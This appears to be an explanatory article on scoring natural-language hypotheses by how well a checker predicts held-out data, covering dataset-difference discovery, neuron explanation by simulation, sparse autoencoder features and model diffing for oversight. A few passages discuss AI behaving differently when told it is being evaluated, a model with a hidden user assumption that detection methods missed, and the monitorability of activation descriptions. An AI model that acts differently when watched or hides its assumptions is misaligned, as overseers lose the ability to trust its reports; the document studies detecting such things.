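# Scoring natural-language hypotheses by whether a checker can use them to predict data

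## What it means to score a stated rule by its predictions

Predictive scoring tests a general statement about data written in ordinary language, usually by a language model. One party reads some of the data and writes the statement. A checker, which may be a person or another model, then gets the statement and a set of new cases, and predicts a fact about each case without seeing the answer. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the statement scores. Researchers use the method mainly to describe how two collections of text differ and what a single unit inside a neural network responds to.

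Suppose an airline has 40,000 passenger reviews, half from economy class and half from first class. A language model reads 200 of them and reports that economy reviews complain about legroom more often. This is plausible, but a model that had read no reviews could have said the same, since complaints about legroom are common online. Nobody at the airline is going to reread all 40,000 reviews to check. But someone can take 200 reviews that the model never saw, hide the cabin class, and mark whether each one complains about legroom. They can then reveal the classes and count the complaints in each.

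### The parts of the test

In this example, "complains about legroom" is the rule. A rule is any statement in ordinary language that a reader can apply to one case at a time, whether its author calls it a hypothesis, an explanation or a description. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, require every rule to be true or false of a single text. For example, "mentions about family" is true of "My daughter loves me" and false of "I'm going to school". A reader can't apply a statement such as "economy passengers are less loyal" to a single review.

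The proposer is the model that reads the data and writes rules. The checker is the party that applies a rule to cases. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) calls the checker a "verifier", much of the work on neurons calls it a "simulator", and other papers use "validator", "scorer" or "judge". A case is a single item that the checker judges, here a review, and the outcome is the hidden fact about it, here the cabin class. The predictive score is a number that measures how well the checker's predictions match the outcomes.

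*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the usual way to propose rules, in which a model lists the patterns it finds in a small sample of labelled texts and the researchers keep the candidates that best tell the groups apart. Some methods instead use a statistical model to find the most predictive features in all the data, and a language model only to put them into words. Next, the checker uses the rule to predict outcomes it hasn't seen, and the experimenter compares the predictions with the actual outcomes. Finally, the experimenter subtracts a baseline, the score the checker could have reached without the rule.

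"Blind" covers two arrangements. In one, the checker answers only whether the rule holds for a case, and the experimenter turns each yes into the prediction "economy". This keeps most of the checker's knowledge of air travel out of the result. In the other, the checker receives the rule and predicts the cabin class itself, so all its knowledge of air travel can affect the result, and the baseline matters much more.

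### Held-out cases and a count of hits

The 200 reviews must be held-out data, meaning cases that the proposer did not see and that nobody used to select the rule. Suppose the proposer writes sixty worthless rules, each with an even chance of being right about any given review. If the experimenter tries all sixty on twenty reviews, the chance that at least one rule gets fifteen or more right is about 71 percent (treating the rules as independent). That rule would look like a discovery, but on average it would get only ten of the next twenty right. Zhong and colleagues, whose 2023 system also starts from sixty candidates, give it only half of each text collection and reserve the other half for the people who evaluate its output.

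Suppose the airline's 200 held-out reviews come out like this:

| | Complains about legroom | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 30 | 70 |
| First class | 10 | 90 |

Precision is the share of the cases picked out by a rule that have the outcome. The rule here picks out 40 reviews, of which 30 are economy, so its precision is 75 percent. Recall is the share of the cases with the outcome that the rule picks out, here 30 of 100 economy reviews, or 30 percent. It is easy to get high precision or high recall alone. The rule "is about a flight" would pick out all 200 reviews and have perfect recall, but its precision would be 50 percent. A rule that fits only one economy review would have perfect precision but a recall of 1 percent.

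Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of economy reviews that the checker gets right (30 percent) and the share of first-class reviews that it gets right (90 percent). Here it is 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for blind guessing.

A true rule can be a weak predictor, so a modest score doesn't prove that the rule is false. The original claim here was only that complaints about legroom are more common in economy reviews. In this sample they are three times as common, even though the rule scores only 60 percent.

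### Neurons, activations and features

The same procedure works on numbers from inside a neural network. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer. At every token, it computes a single number, called its activation, from its inputs, and researchers say it "fires" where that number is high. "This neuron responds to sports" is then a rule, each token is a case, and the activation is the outcome. A team at OpenAI introduced this version in 2023. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises it as one model writing the description and another predicting the activations from it.

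Here the outcome is a quantity, and the usual score is the Pearson correlation, written r. Take the five tokens "They watched football on television", with true activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A checker with the sports rule predicts 0, 5, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation measures whether the two lists rise above and fall below their own averages in the same places:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

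where a stands for the true activations, p for the predictions, and the bars for averages. The averages are 2 and 3, the top line comes to 50, the bottom line to √(48 × 80), or about 62, and r is about 0.81. The highest possible value is 1, and 0 means no linear relation. If the checker doubled all its predictions, r would not move, so it earns credit for the pattern and none for the scale. In practice researchers pool the tokens of many passages into one calculation.

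Neurons are hard to describe because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to reproduce the first network's activations through a much wider middle layer, where only a few units may be active at once. Each unit in that layer is a feature and corresponds to a particular combination of neuron activations. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

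A large sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having a model describe a million of them costs $200, but no person will ever read all those descriptions, let alone check them.

Each feature is also active in very few passages, which make up less than 0.01 percent of the relevant text by Paulo and colleagues' figure. They therefore argue that a description should work first of all as a yes-or-no classifier of passages. Plain accuracy is useless for judging this because a checker that always answers "no" is right more than 99.99 percent of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

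Precision depends heavily on how the experimenter mixes the cases. Suppose a checker recognises 90 percent of the passages where a feature fires and wrongly says yes to 1 percent of the others. On a test with 100 passages of each kind, 90 of its 91 yeses are right. On a million passages of ordinary text, of which 100 make the feature fire, the same checker produces 90 right yeses and 9,999 wrong ones, so precision drops below 1 percent. Balanced accuracy is 94.5 percent both times, which is convenient for comparing tests but doesn't show that almost every yes is wrong in ordinary text.

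### Subtracting what the checker could do anyway

Suppose the airline's checker uses the rule to predict the cabin class for each of the 200 reviews and gets 120 right. Chance would give 100. But a checker without the rule might get 112 right, because reviews mention champagne and lounges. This score without the rule is the rule-free baseline. The rule would then have added eight correct answers, and the other twelve above chance would come from the checker's general knowledge.

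*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests how a question-answering model's explanation affects a predictor's ability to guess the model's response to a changed question. The predictor guesses once knowing the original question and answer, and again with the explanation added. Nothing else differs between the two rounds, so the explanation accounts for any change in accuracy beyond what chance would produce.

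Another comparison, called a shuffled control, gives the checker the same task but a rule written for something else. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, accepts a score as evidence about a description only if the checker beats every rule-free guess on the same cases and does no better than the best of those guesses when the descriptions are shuffled. For 49 features on passages cut at random from ordinary text, one checker reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, while the best guess from a token's position alone scored 0.015. A correlation of 0.331 is modest (squared, it accounts for about 11 percent of the variation), but nearly all of it depends on having the right description.

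### Sounding right and matching an answer key

A judge's ratings of rules may not track how well the rules predict, though they are simpler to collect. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, compared the two measures on five tasks, including spotting truthful hotel reviews and recognising pneumonia in medical images. They had a language model rate rules for helpfulness, defined as how well a rule captures the pattern and carries over to new examples, and measured how accurately single rules classified test cases. The ratings ranged only from 3.80 to 4.08 out of five across the methods of writing rules, and the differences did not follow accuracy. Rules from the lowest-rated method averaged 66.7 percent correct, within a tenth of a point of the best, while rules from the highest-rated method averaged 63.0 percent.

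The same experiments are relevant to the worry about the airline's model. With the simplest method, the best rules written from thirty labelled examples were 68.6 percent accurate, and so were the best rules written from no examples. A predictive score therefore tests the rule but doesn't show whether the proposer learned it from the data.

Implausible explanations can also predict well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a method related to predictive scoring, in which one model describes a set of activations in words and another rebuilds the activations from the words alone. A system that started out producing implausible claims recovered 0.68 of the variation by the end of training, compared with 0.70 for the standard system. Sensible wording was therefore hardly necessary for rebuilding the activations.

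In most of machine learning, the standard way to grade a model is to compare its answer with a reference. A person writes the correct description, and the grader checks whether the model's description means the same thing. This works when someone already knows the answer. Zhong and colleagues used this method in 2023 for artificial text collections with planted differences, but not for their 675 real problems, where the goal was to find things nobody had written down. On those problems, comparison with a reference would count a true but unexpected rule as a mistake. Scoring a rule by its predictions on held-out cases requires no reference description, only the outcome of each case.

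Predictive scoring cannot determine whether a rule is useful. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a teacher who wants to know how the style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones. The rule "achieves higher scores" separates the two groups perfectly but is no use to the teacher, so they have evaluators rate relevance separately.

### Why overseers want such a test

An overseer here is someone who must decide whether to rely on an AI system's conclusions without being able to repeat the work behind them. Scoring a rule by its predictions is useful to an overseer because testing a rule this way can be easier than discovering it. To discover that patients on one drug mention feelings of paranoia more often than patients on another, a doctor would have to read thousands of reports without knowing what to look for. But the doctor can decide in a few seconds whether one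 report mentions paranoia, and a few hundred such decisions can test the claim.

The difference exists only when the rule is about something the checker can recognise in a single case. Zhong and colleagues concede that their measures cannot handle discoveries that take extensive expert knowledge to judge.

When the data are an AI system's behaviour, prediction is often the overseer's goal. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for predicting that behaviour simulatability. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from measures of how concise an explanation is or how well it reflects the model's decision process, because those don't capture whether anyone can use the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb".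 The policy is silly, but the explanation is excellent because an auditor can use it to work out which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will accept.

How much an overseer should rely on a score depends on what a good score shows about the rule and about cases outside the test, and on how a bad rule can earn a good score. For example, the airline's model might have written "is unhappy with the seating", and a well-meaning checker who knows what economy class is like would probably have predicted just as well from that rule.

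## Scoring a stated difference between two collections of text

In 2022 Zhong and colleagues built a system for problems like the airline's, where the goal is to find a rule that is true of one collection of texts more often than of another. Their models are long out of date, but researchers still use their sequence of steps. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies it to images instead of texts. It helps to understand how Zhong and colleagues computed their score, because several later scores are the same number in another form.

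### Ranking sixty candidates by comparing pairs

The proposer was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could process only about 2,000 tokens at once, so the prompt had room for five texts from each collection and the start of a sentence for the model to finish, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Without constraints, GPT-3 would typically write something like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and the second is about a whole group, so nobody can check it on a single text. The researchers therefore blocked words such as "group" and cut each completion at the first comma or full stop.

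Five texts are a small sample, and where the two collections overlap, some of the five may not show the difference. To get clearer examples, the researchers trained a small classifier to guess which collection each text came from. They drew ten sets of texts from the 5 percent it was most confident about, ten from the top 20 percent and ten from the whole collection. GPT-3 completed each of the thirty resulting prompts twice, producing sixty candidate rules.

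The checker then had to rank them, and it did so by comparing texts in pairs. Take one text x₁ from collection D₁ and one text x₀ from collection D₀. For a rule h, let h(x₁, x₀) be 1 if people would say that the rule fits x₁ better than x₀, and 0 if they would not. The score, which Zhong and colleagues call classification accuracy, is the average over random pairs:

CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)], with x₁ drawn from D₁ and x₀ from D₀

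Asking people about hundreds of pairs for each of sixty rules would have cost too much, so a question-answering model called UnifiedQA stood in for them. It received the two texts, labelled A and B, with a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" A model that said yes to everything would give every rule a perfect score this way. The researchers therefore asked each question twice, the second time with the texts in the opposite order, and combined the answers:

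ĥ(x₁, x₀) = ½ [c(x₁, x₀) − c(x₀, x₁) + 1]

where c is 1 if the checker says yes and 0 if it says no. A yes followed by a no gives 1, and a no followed by a yes gives 0. If the checker gives the same answer both times, the pair counts as ½, so a checker that always says yes now gives every rule a score of 0.5, no better than guessing.

The system averaged this over 400 random pairs for each rule and returned the five rules with the highest scores. An average over 400 pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.025, which is small enough to rule out a useless rule, but the order of two rules scoring 0.60 and 0.62 could easily be due to chance.

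### How often the ranking found the right rule

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 datasets that came with a human description of what set one class of texts apart. They rated the top five rules for each dataset without knowing which version of the system had written them, and counted a success if any of the five meant the same or nearly the same as the human description.

| Version of the system | Same meaning | Close | Success rate |
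|---|---|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, no checker | 4 | 0 | 7% |
| The same, with the checker | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| The same, with the checker and a fine-tuned proposer | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, fine-tuned, with the checker | 31 | 10 | 76% |

Adding the checker, which had extra training for the job, raised the success rate from 7 to 31 percent with no change to the proposer. Fine-tuning the proposer, or training it further on examples of the task, raised the rate again. The examples came from 302 rules that the researchers had collected by hand, and they worried that the proposer might simply be repeating those rules. But a version that could only return rules from that list succeeded on only 10 of the 54 datasets.

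The 76 percent figure is based on five attempts per dataset. The top-ranked rule alone was the same as the human description, or close to it, for 32 datasets (59 percent). For another 16, it was only correlated with the human description. In one dataset, for example, people had written "describes a situation where people need shelter" and the best the system offered was "is about earthquake". Texts about earthquakes often describe people who need shelter, so both rules will pick the right text from most pairs. We therefore can't tell from accuracy on pairs which one the dataset's makers had in mind.

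Sometimes the human description was wrong. Several research teams had used a 2004 dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class as "is a quote from a film review". Zhong and colleagues checked the original paper and found that the dataset contained 5,000 snippets from film reviews and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries. A model could therefore do well on this test by recognising film reviews, without detecting subjectivity. The benchmark still counted both of the system's descriptions as failures because they did not match the human ones.

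One smaller experiment compared the system with a person. An author of the paper read 20 sentences from each of ten clusters of Wikipedia text and described what each cluster had in common. Crowd workers then judged pairs of sentences using the author's descriptions and the system's. Their accuracy averaged 0.80 with the system's descriptions and 0.77 with the author's. This shows rough parity at most, because the experiment covered only one person and ten clusters, and that same person had picked the best of the system's five suggestions for each cluster.

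### From pairs to a difference in frequency

Comparison in pairs suits rules such as "is longer", but an accuracy of 0.58 doesn't tell a reader how common anything is. In their 2023 system, named D5, Zhong and colleagues had the checker read one text at a time. The score, which they call validity, is how often the rule holds in collection A minus how often it holds in collection B:

V(h) = E[T(h, x) for x in A] − E[T(h, x) for x in B]

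T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that rule h is true of text x. Three crowd workers each rate this on a scale from "certainly no" (0) to "certainly yes" (1). A worker can also answer that the question is confusing, which counts as two neutral votes. An unclear rule therefore scores closer to 0.5 in both collections, which moves V towards zero. The instructions warn workers not to give credit for a general impression. For instance, a review that praises the airline staff does not satisfy "mentions that the breakfast is good".

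Suppose a rule is true of 40 of 100 texts in A and 24 of 100 texts in B. Then V = 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. To see what this means for pairs, draw one text from each collection at random:

| The rule is true of | Share of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| only the text from A | 0.40 × 0.76 = 0.304 | right |
| only the text from B | 0.60 × 0.24 = 0.144 | wrong |
| both texts | 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096 | tie |
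| neither text | 0.60 × 0.76 = 0.456 | tie |

More than half the pairs are ties. With ties counted as ½, as in the order-swapped formula, the pairwise accuracy is 0.304 + ½ × 0.552 = 0.58. The same sum with letters in place of the numbers always comes out as

pairwise accuracy = (1 + V) / 2

Balanced accuracy is also (1 + V)/2. In the airline example, the rule was true of 30 percent of economy reviews and 10 percent of first-class ones, which gives a V of 0.20 and a balanced accuracy of 60 percent. For a yes-or-no rule, a V of 0.16 and a balanced accuracy of 58 percent are the same result, even though the V can sound respectable and the accuracy nearly worthless.

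The formula does not work for differences of degree, because the checker reads each text on its own and cannot compare it with another. If every text in A has twelve sentences and every text in B has ten, a checker given one text from each can use "is longer" to pick out the text from A every time. But "is long" may well be true of all the texts or of none, which gives a V of zero.

It also restricts how the proposer can phrase a rule. D5 has a language model remove comparisons, so that "is more likely to include slang or colloquial terms" becomes "includes slang or colloquial terms". Other wordings are harder to repair, such as "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful", which D5 proposed when it compared reviews of American Airlines with reviews of Delta. Read literally, this is true only of reviews of American Airlines, so it would get a positive V even if the staff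 of both airlines were equally rude. The rule would be a fair test if it didn't name the airline.

The proposer sees up to 25 texts at a time from each collection, all from the half that D5 may use. The automatic checker, a language model trained to imitate the crowd workers, filters the candidates on the same half. It drops every rule whose advantage in A has more than a 1 in 1,000 probability of arising by chance. This selection tends to inflate the automatic scores of the surviving rules, so for the final V people judge texts from the reserved half. (In all thirteen discoveries that Zhong and colleagues published with both scores, the automatic score was higher than the human one.)

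### Valid rules that answer the wrong question

The teacher's rule "achieves higher scores" is useless because it restates how the essays were sorted, and testing it on more held-out data won't reveal the problem. "Contains news from 2008" has the same problem in a comparison of news from 2008 and 2007. The separate relevance rating runs from 0 to 2 and depends on a goal that the user states in advance. For the teacher, "write in first person" gets 2 because it describes style, "use the word 'I'" gets 1 because it only hints at a style, and "argue for abortion" gets 0.

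A stated goal also helps the proposer write relevant rules. On 100 real problems, the researchers rated 79 percent of the rules as fully relevant when the proposer knew the goal and 52 percent when it did not. All three raters independently found the improvement, though they agreed only moderately about individual rules. Crowd workers saw a much smaller gain, from 1.44 to 1.56 points on average, and their ratings hardly correlated with the researchers'. Relevance depends on who is asking, unlike validity, which strangers can measure with at least roughly the same results.

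To find out how much the goal and the checker each contribute, Zhong and colleagues built a set of 300 artificial problems called SynD5. In each one, a language model wrote two small collections that differed in two ways. For example, collection A might be mostly about sports and entirely in English, and collection B mostly about art and entirely in French. If the stated goal was to compare topics, the correct answer was "is sports-related", and the difference in language was a deliberate distraction. Another language model judged whether the system's answer meant the same as the correct one.

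With GPT-4 as the proposer and a stated goal, the system was correct 8 percent of the time when it returned a random candidate and 27 percent of the time when it returned the candidate the checker scored highest. Without a stated goal, the checker raised accuracy only from 5 to 15 percent. This smaller gain is expected from the definition of V. "Is in English" was true of every text in A and no text in B, while the planted topic in many problems covered only 60 or 80 percent of the texts, so ranking by V alone should put the language difference above the planted topic.

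The 27 percent figure is low partly because the test was strict about wording. When the researchers also accepted answers similar to the correct one, the checker raised the success rate from 24 to 53 percent. On collections of *New York Times* articles sorted by topic and location, GPT-4 was right 55 percent of the time with both the goal and the checker, and 16 percent of the time with neither.

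### What real differences look like

OpenD5, the set of real problems, contains 4.4 million texts from fields such as politics, business and education. D5 produced 3,296 rules for these problems. Estimating V with crowd workers is expensive, so the researchers selected 21 rules for people to check, which cost about $1,500.

The rules that passed have low scores. Reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself, with a V of 0.16, the figure in the worked example. Donald Trump's speeches on immigration referred to illegal immigrants as criminals more often than Barack Obama's did (0.09), and women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's (0.08). Even the rule "discusses coronavirus-related topics" had a V of only 0.21 when news headlines from 2020 were compared with those from 2019, because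 most headlines in 2020 were still about something else. A V of 0.1 or 0.2 can therefore come from a large and obvious change that shows up in a minority of texts.

### Finding the difference in numbers first

A proposer that reads a few dozen texts will miss anything too rare to appear in them. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead turn each text into a list of numbers, find the direction in those numbers that best accounts for the data, and then ask a language model to describe that direction. They favour the candidate descriptions whose yes-or-no answers correlate best with it. They then use these descriptions as parts of ordinary statistical models, for example to sort texts into groups or to track a topic over time.

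Their tests also show why it helps to compare rules by the texts they match. When the method sorted encyclopaedia entries into topics, it produced "sports" for the reference topic "athlete" and "music" for "artist". Judged by wording, both pairs were rated half similar. But "sports" matched almost the same entries as "athlete", with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.98, while the score for "music" and "artist" was only 0.37.

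*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) uses the features of a sparse autoencoder as candidate differences. The method passes every text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose autoencoder has about 61,500 features with existing descriptions. The texts can come from any source, because the reader only labels them. A feature counts as present in a text if it is active on at least one token. For each feature, the method subtracts the share of texts containing it in one collection from the share in the other, then keeps up to 200 features with the largest differences above 3 percentage points.

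The existing descriptions are often poor, so a language model writes new ones after seeing ten texts where the feature was active and ten where it was not. It then condenses these into at most ten rules, each phrased as a statement about a single response. A language model judge then reads one rule and one response at a time and answers yes or no, with instructions to say no when unsure. The difference between the two collections' shares of yes answers is V, with the judge as the checker. Jiang and colleagues count a difference as valid if it is larger than 1 percentage point.

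They used this mainly to compare how language models behave. In one experiment, Grok-4 and nine other leading models of 2025 answered the same 1,000 chat prompts, and each rule's score was how often it held for Grok-4's responses minus how often it held for those of the next-highest model. Grok-4 ended with a polite offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than the runner-up, GPT-5, and asked for more context or details nearly 46 points more often. In similar comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with a confident or enthusiastic agreement to help 51 points more often than any other model, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38 points more often.

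Another experiment gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, with and without a system message (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that read "[You are being evaluated]". With the message, the model gave structured, step-by-step solutions 22 points more often. A message saying that it was being deployed in production also made it break problems into explicit steps more often, by 18 points. Much of the effect may therefore come from having any such message at all, and the score for the first comparison is not enough to conclude that the model behaves differently under test.

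Differences of 20 or 50 points on 1,000 responses are far larger than chance would produce. The 1-point threshold is a much weaker test. If two models each have a 5 percent chance of satisfying a rule on any response, and the responses are independent, a given model will score at least a point higher than the other in about one comparison in seven. Several of the published differences are this small, including one of 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge also scores every response, including those the system used to find the features, so the test has no held-out half like D5's.

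Jiang and colleagues compared their method with two others in which a language model reads the responses side by side and lists the differences. The autoencoder's rules showed larger differences on average, and finding them took roughly half to one eighth as many tokens. The advantage was clearest when many models were compared. With only two collections, the simpler methods did about as well, and one of them also found Grok-4's habit of offering further help, with almost the same score.

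In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested the rules on 500 held-out prompts and found that an improved version of the simpler approach roughly matched the autoencoder. They report separate numbers for how often a rule applies and how reliably it points to the right model, because a single difference in frequency mixes the two. Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that the user was a woman, because the model almost never stated this assumption in the text that the methods compare.

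### Planted differences and high scores

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) combine most of the precautions described so far. They give two versions of a model the same prompts, grouped by topic, and show the proposer about 20 pairs of responses from one group. The checker then gets the rule and a single response to a held-out prompt, with no label showing which version produced it, and rates from 0 to 100 which version the response fits better. The score is the AUC, which is equivalent to the pairwise accuracy used in 2022. It is the probability that a random response from one version gets a higher rating than a random response from the other, with ties counted as ½.

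One test of the procedure compared two copies of a model, only one of which was instructed to adopt a persona. The test covered 36 personas, with four runs each, and used prompts about unrelated traits. Every run produced at least one rule that named the persona, and on average 65 percent of the prompt groups produced such a rule. These rules had an average AUC of 0.96 on new prompts from the same group.

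The rules that failed to name the persona averaged 0.90. Most of them described related but less specific traits, which predicted well because the instruction really did cause them. Someone who saw only one of these rules and its score would have no reason to suspect that a more accurate description existed. The gap was wider on prompts from other groups, at 0.92 against 0.82, so testing a rule outside the topic where the proposer found it helps to distinguish rules that name the persona from rules that don't.

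Real changes to a model are harder to detect than planted ones. When Pope and colleagues compared a small Llama model with a version trained on another model's written reasoning, about 108 of 135 rules passed their statistical test, with an average AUC of 0.74. The weakest passing rule had an AUC of about 0.59. A yes-or-no rule with that score might be true of 40 percent of one model's responses and 21 percent of the other's.

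## Scoring a description of a neuron by predicting its activations

A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a checker that tests a rule about a neuron has to predict a long list of numbers, rather than which of two collections a text came from. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI worked out the standard way to do this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to write and score a rule for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Both models are now obsolete, but *NeuronScope* (2026) still defines the score in the same way, as the correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out text.

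### Explain, simulate, compare

The first step is to find text that makes the neuron fire. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and took each neuron's examples from the 20 passages that activated it most. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these passages led to better rules than random ones did. GPT-4, the proposer, received each example as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation next to each token. Raw activations can cover any range, so the researchers rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short rule.

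In the second step, GPT-4 acted as the checker. It received only the rule, some new text and the advice that most activations would be 0, and it predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token. Researchers call this method simulation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and Bills and colleagues used the average of the eleven numbers, weighted by those probabilities, as the prediction. If the checker gave 8 and 10 a probability of one half each, its prediction was 9. They could also get the predictions for a whole passage from a single prompt by putting "unknown" where each number belonged and reading the probabilities at those positions.

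The last step is to compute the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to dogs and more weakly to other pets, and the test text is "Vets tell owners dogs chase cats", with one token per word.

| | Vets | tell | owners | dogs | chase | cats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | |
| Predictions from "dogs, and more weakly other pets" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
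| Predictions from "dogs, and more weakly other living things" | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.79 |

Correlation ignores scale, so the first rule gets a perfect score even though both of its nonzero predictions are too high by a factor of 1.25. For the same reason, rescaling to 0–10 doesn't affect the score, and the predictions don't need to be converted back.

For the second rule, the numerator of the correlation formula is 50 and the denominator is √(56 × 70.8), or about 63, so the score is about 0.79. Two of the four tokens the rule picks out are wrong, a precision of 50 percent, but these mistakes lower the score by only about a fifth. The token "dogs" alone contributes 35 of the 50 in the numerator, because it is far above average in both lists. A rule that predicts the highest activations well can therefore score high despite errors on many other tokens.

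### Random passages or the strongest ones

The score also depends on which passages the checker sees. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a hundred, five random passages will contain no activation about 95 percent of the time. The true values then don't vary, so the correlation can't be calculated.

Bills and colleagues therefore reported two scores. One used only random passages, and the other, called top-and-random, also included passages where the neuron was most active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the top-and-random test as using ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

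The random score is easier to interpret because it shows how well the rule accounts for the neuron in ordinary text. The top-and-random score mainly shows whether the rule covers the strongest activations. This is a reasonable test when a neuron responds to several unrelated things and the rule describes only the main one. But *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) points out that the top-and-random score is biased. The top passages contain many tokens where the neuron fires, and the test may contain few tokens where an over-broad rule would wrongly predict that the neuron fires. Predictions that are too low therefore reduce the score more than predictions that are too high.

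Huang and colleagues built a stricter test for 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, and measured a precision of 64 percent and a recall of 50 percent. Even for these high-scoring descriptions, the neuron failed to fire in about a third of the cases where the description implied it would, and the description missed half of the cases where the neuron did fire.

### Mostly low scores

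OpenAI reported that the vast majority of rules scored poorly. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 percent of the total, with a rule that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. Scores were lower in deeper layers and dropped sharply for neurons in larger models.

People wrote better rules than GPT-4 did. According to Atkinson and Feucht, they were also better at the checker's job, although larger checkers came closer to them than smaller ones. A low score could therefore mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad rule, that it misapplied a good one, or that the neuron does something no short rule can cover.

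In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4 list possible counterexamples to its own rule, then revise the rule after seeing the neuron's activations on them. This raised the scores, so some of the original rules could have been better. In another, they looked for combinations of neurons that would be easier to describe than single ones. They started from a random combination, had GPT-4 write a rule and predict activations from it, and adjusted the combination so that its activations fitted the predictions more closely. Repeating this in layer 10 gave an average score of 0.718. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the method changes the combination to fit the rule. But an increase from 0.147 to 0.718 suggests that the scores were low largely because the rules described single neurons, which is consistent with the later move to sparse autoencoders.

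### Checking the score against ablation and human preference

Correlation was a substitute for a more expensive measure. In ablation scoring, the experimenter replaces the neuron's activations with the checker's predictions while the model is running and measures how much the model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is

ablation score = 1 − D(predictions) / D(average)

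D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their normal values after the replacement. D(predictions) is the divergence when the checker's predictions replace the true activations, and D(average) is the divergence when the neuron is fixed at its average value. If these are 0.004 and 0.010, the ablation score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the model's output stayed the same, and 0 means the predictions worked no better than the constant average.

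Unlike correlation, this measure depends on scale. The predictions 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 5 correlated perfectly in the example but would feed too large a signal into the next layer. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) therefore uses two extra parameters to match the predictions to the size of the real activations before making the replacement. Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for ablation scores and used it for most of their results.

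Neither number shows what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might be preparing the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. "Fires on full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases, and the only way to tell them apart would be to intervene on the neuron and measure specific effects.

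Another worry was that the proposer and the checker, both GPT-4, might share a code that people couldn't follow. A rule written in that code could predict activations perfectly without explaining anything. Bills and colleagues asked people which rules they preferred, and people tended to prefer the ones with higher scores. This makes a private code unlikely as a general explanation of high scores. It is weaker evidence against a more ordinary problem that *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* raises, in which the proposer and the checker misunderstand a concept in the same way.

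### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token is slow, and sparse autoencoders produce far more features than GPT-2 XL has neurons. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI released software for two tests that take less compute, which Paulo and colleagues developed further. Both tests replace the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions.

In detection, the checker reads a rule and five short passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. Given a rule about positions in American football, especially the tight end, it should select a passage about the "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" but not one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. It doesn't need to identify which word activates the feature.

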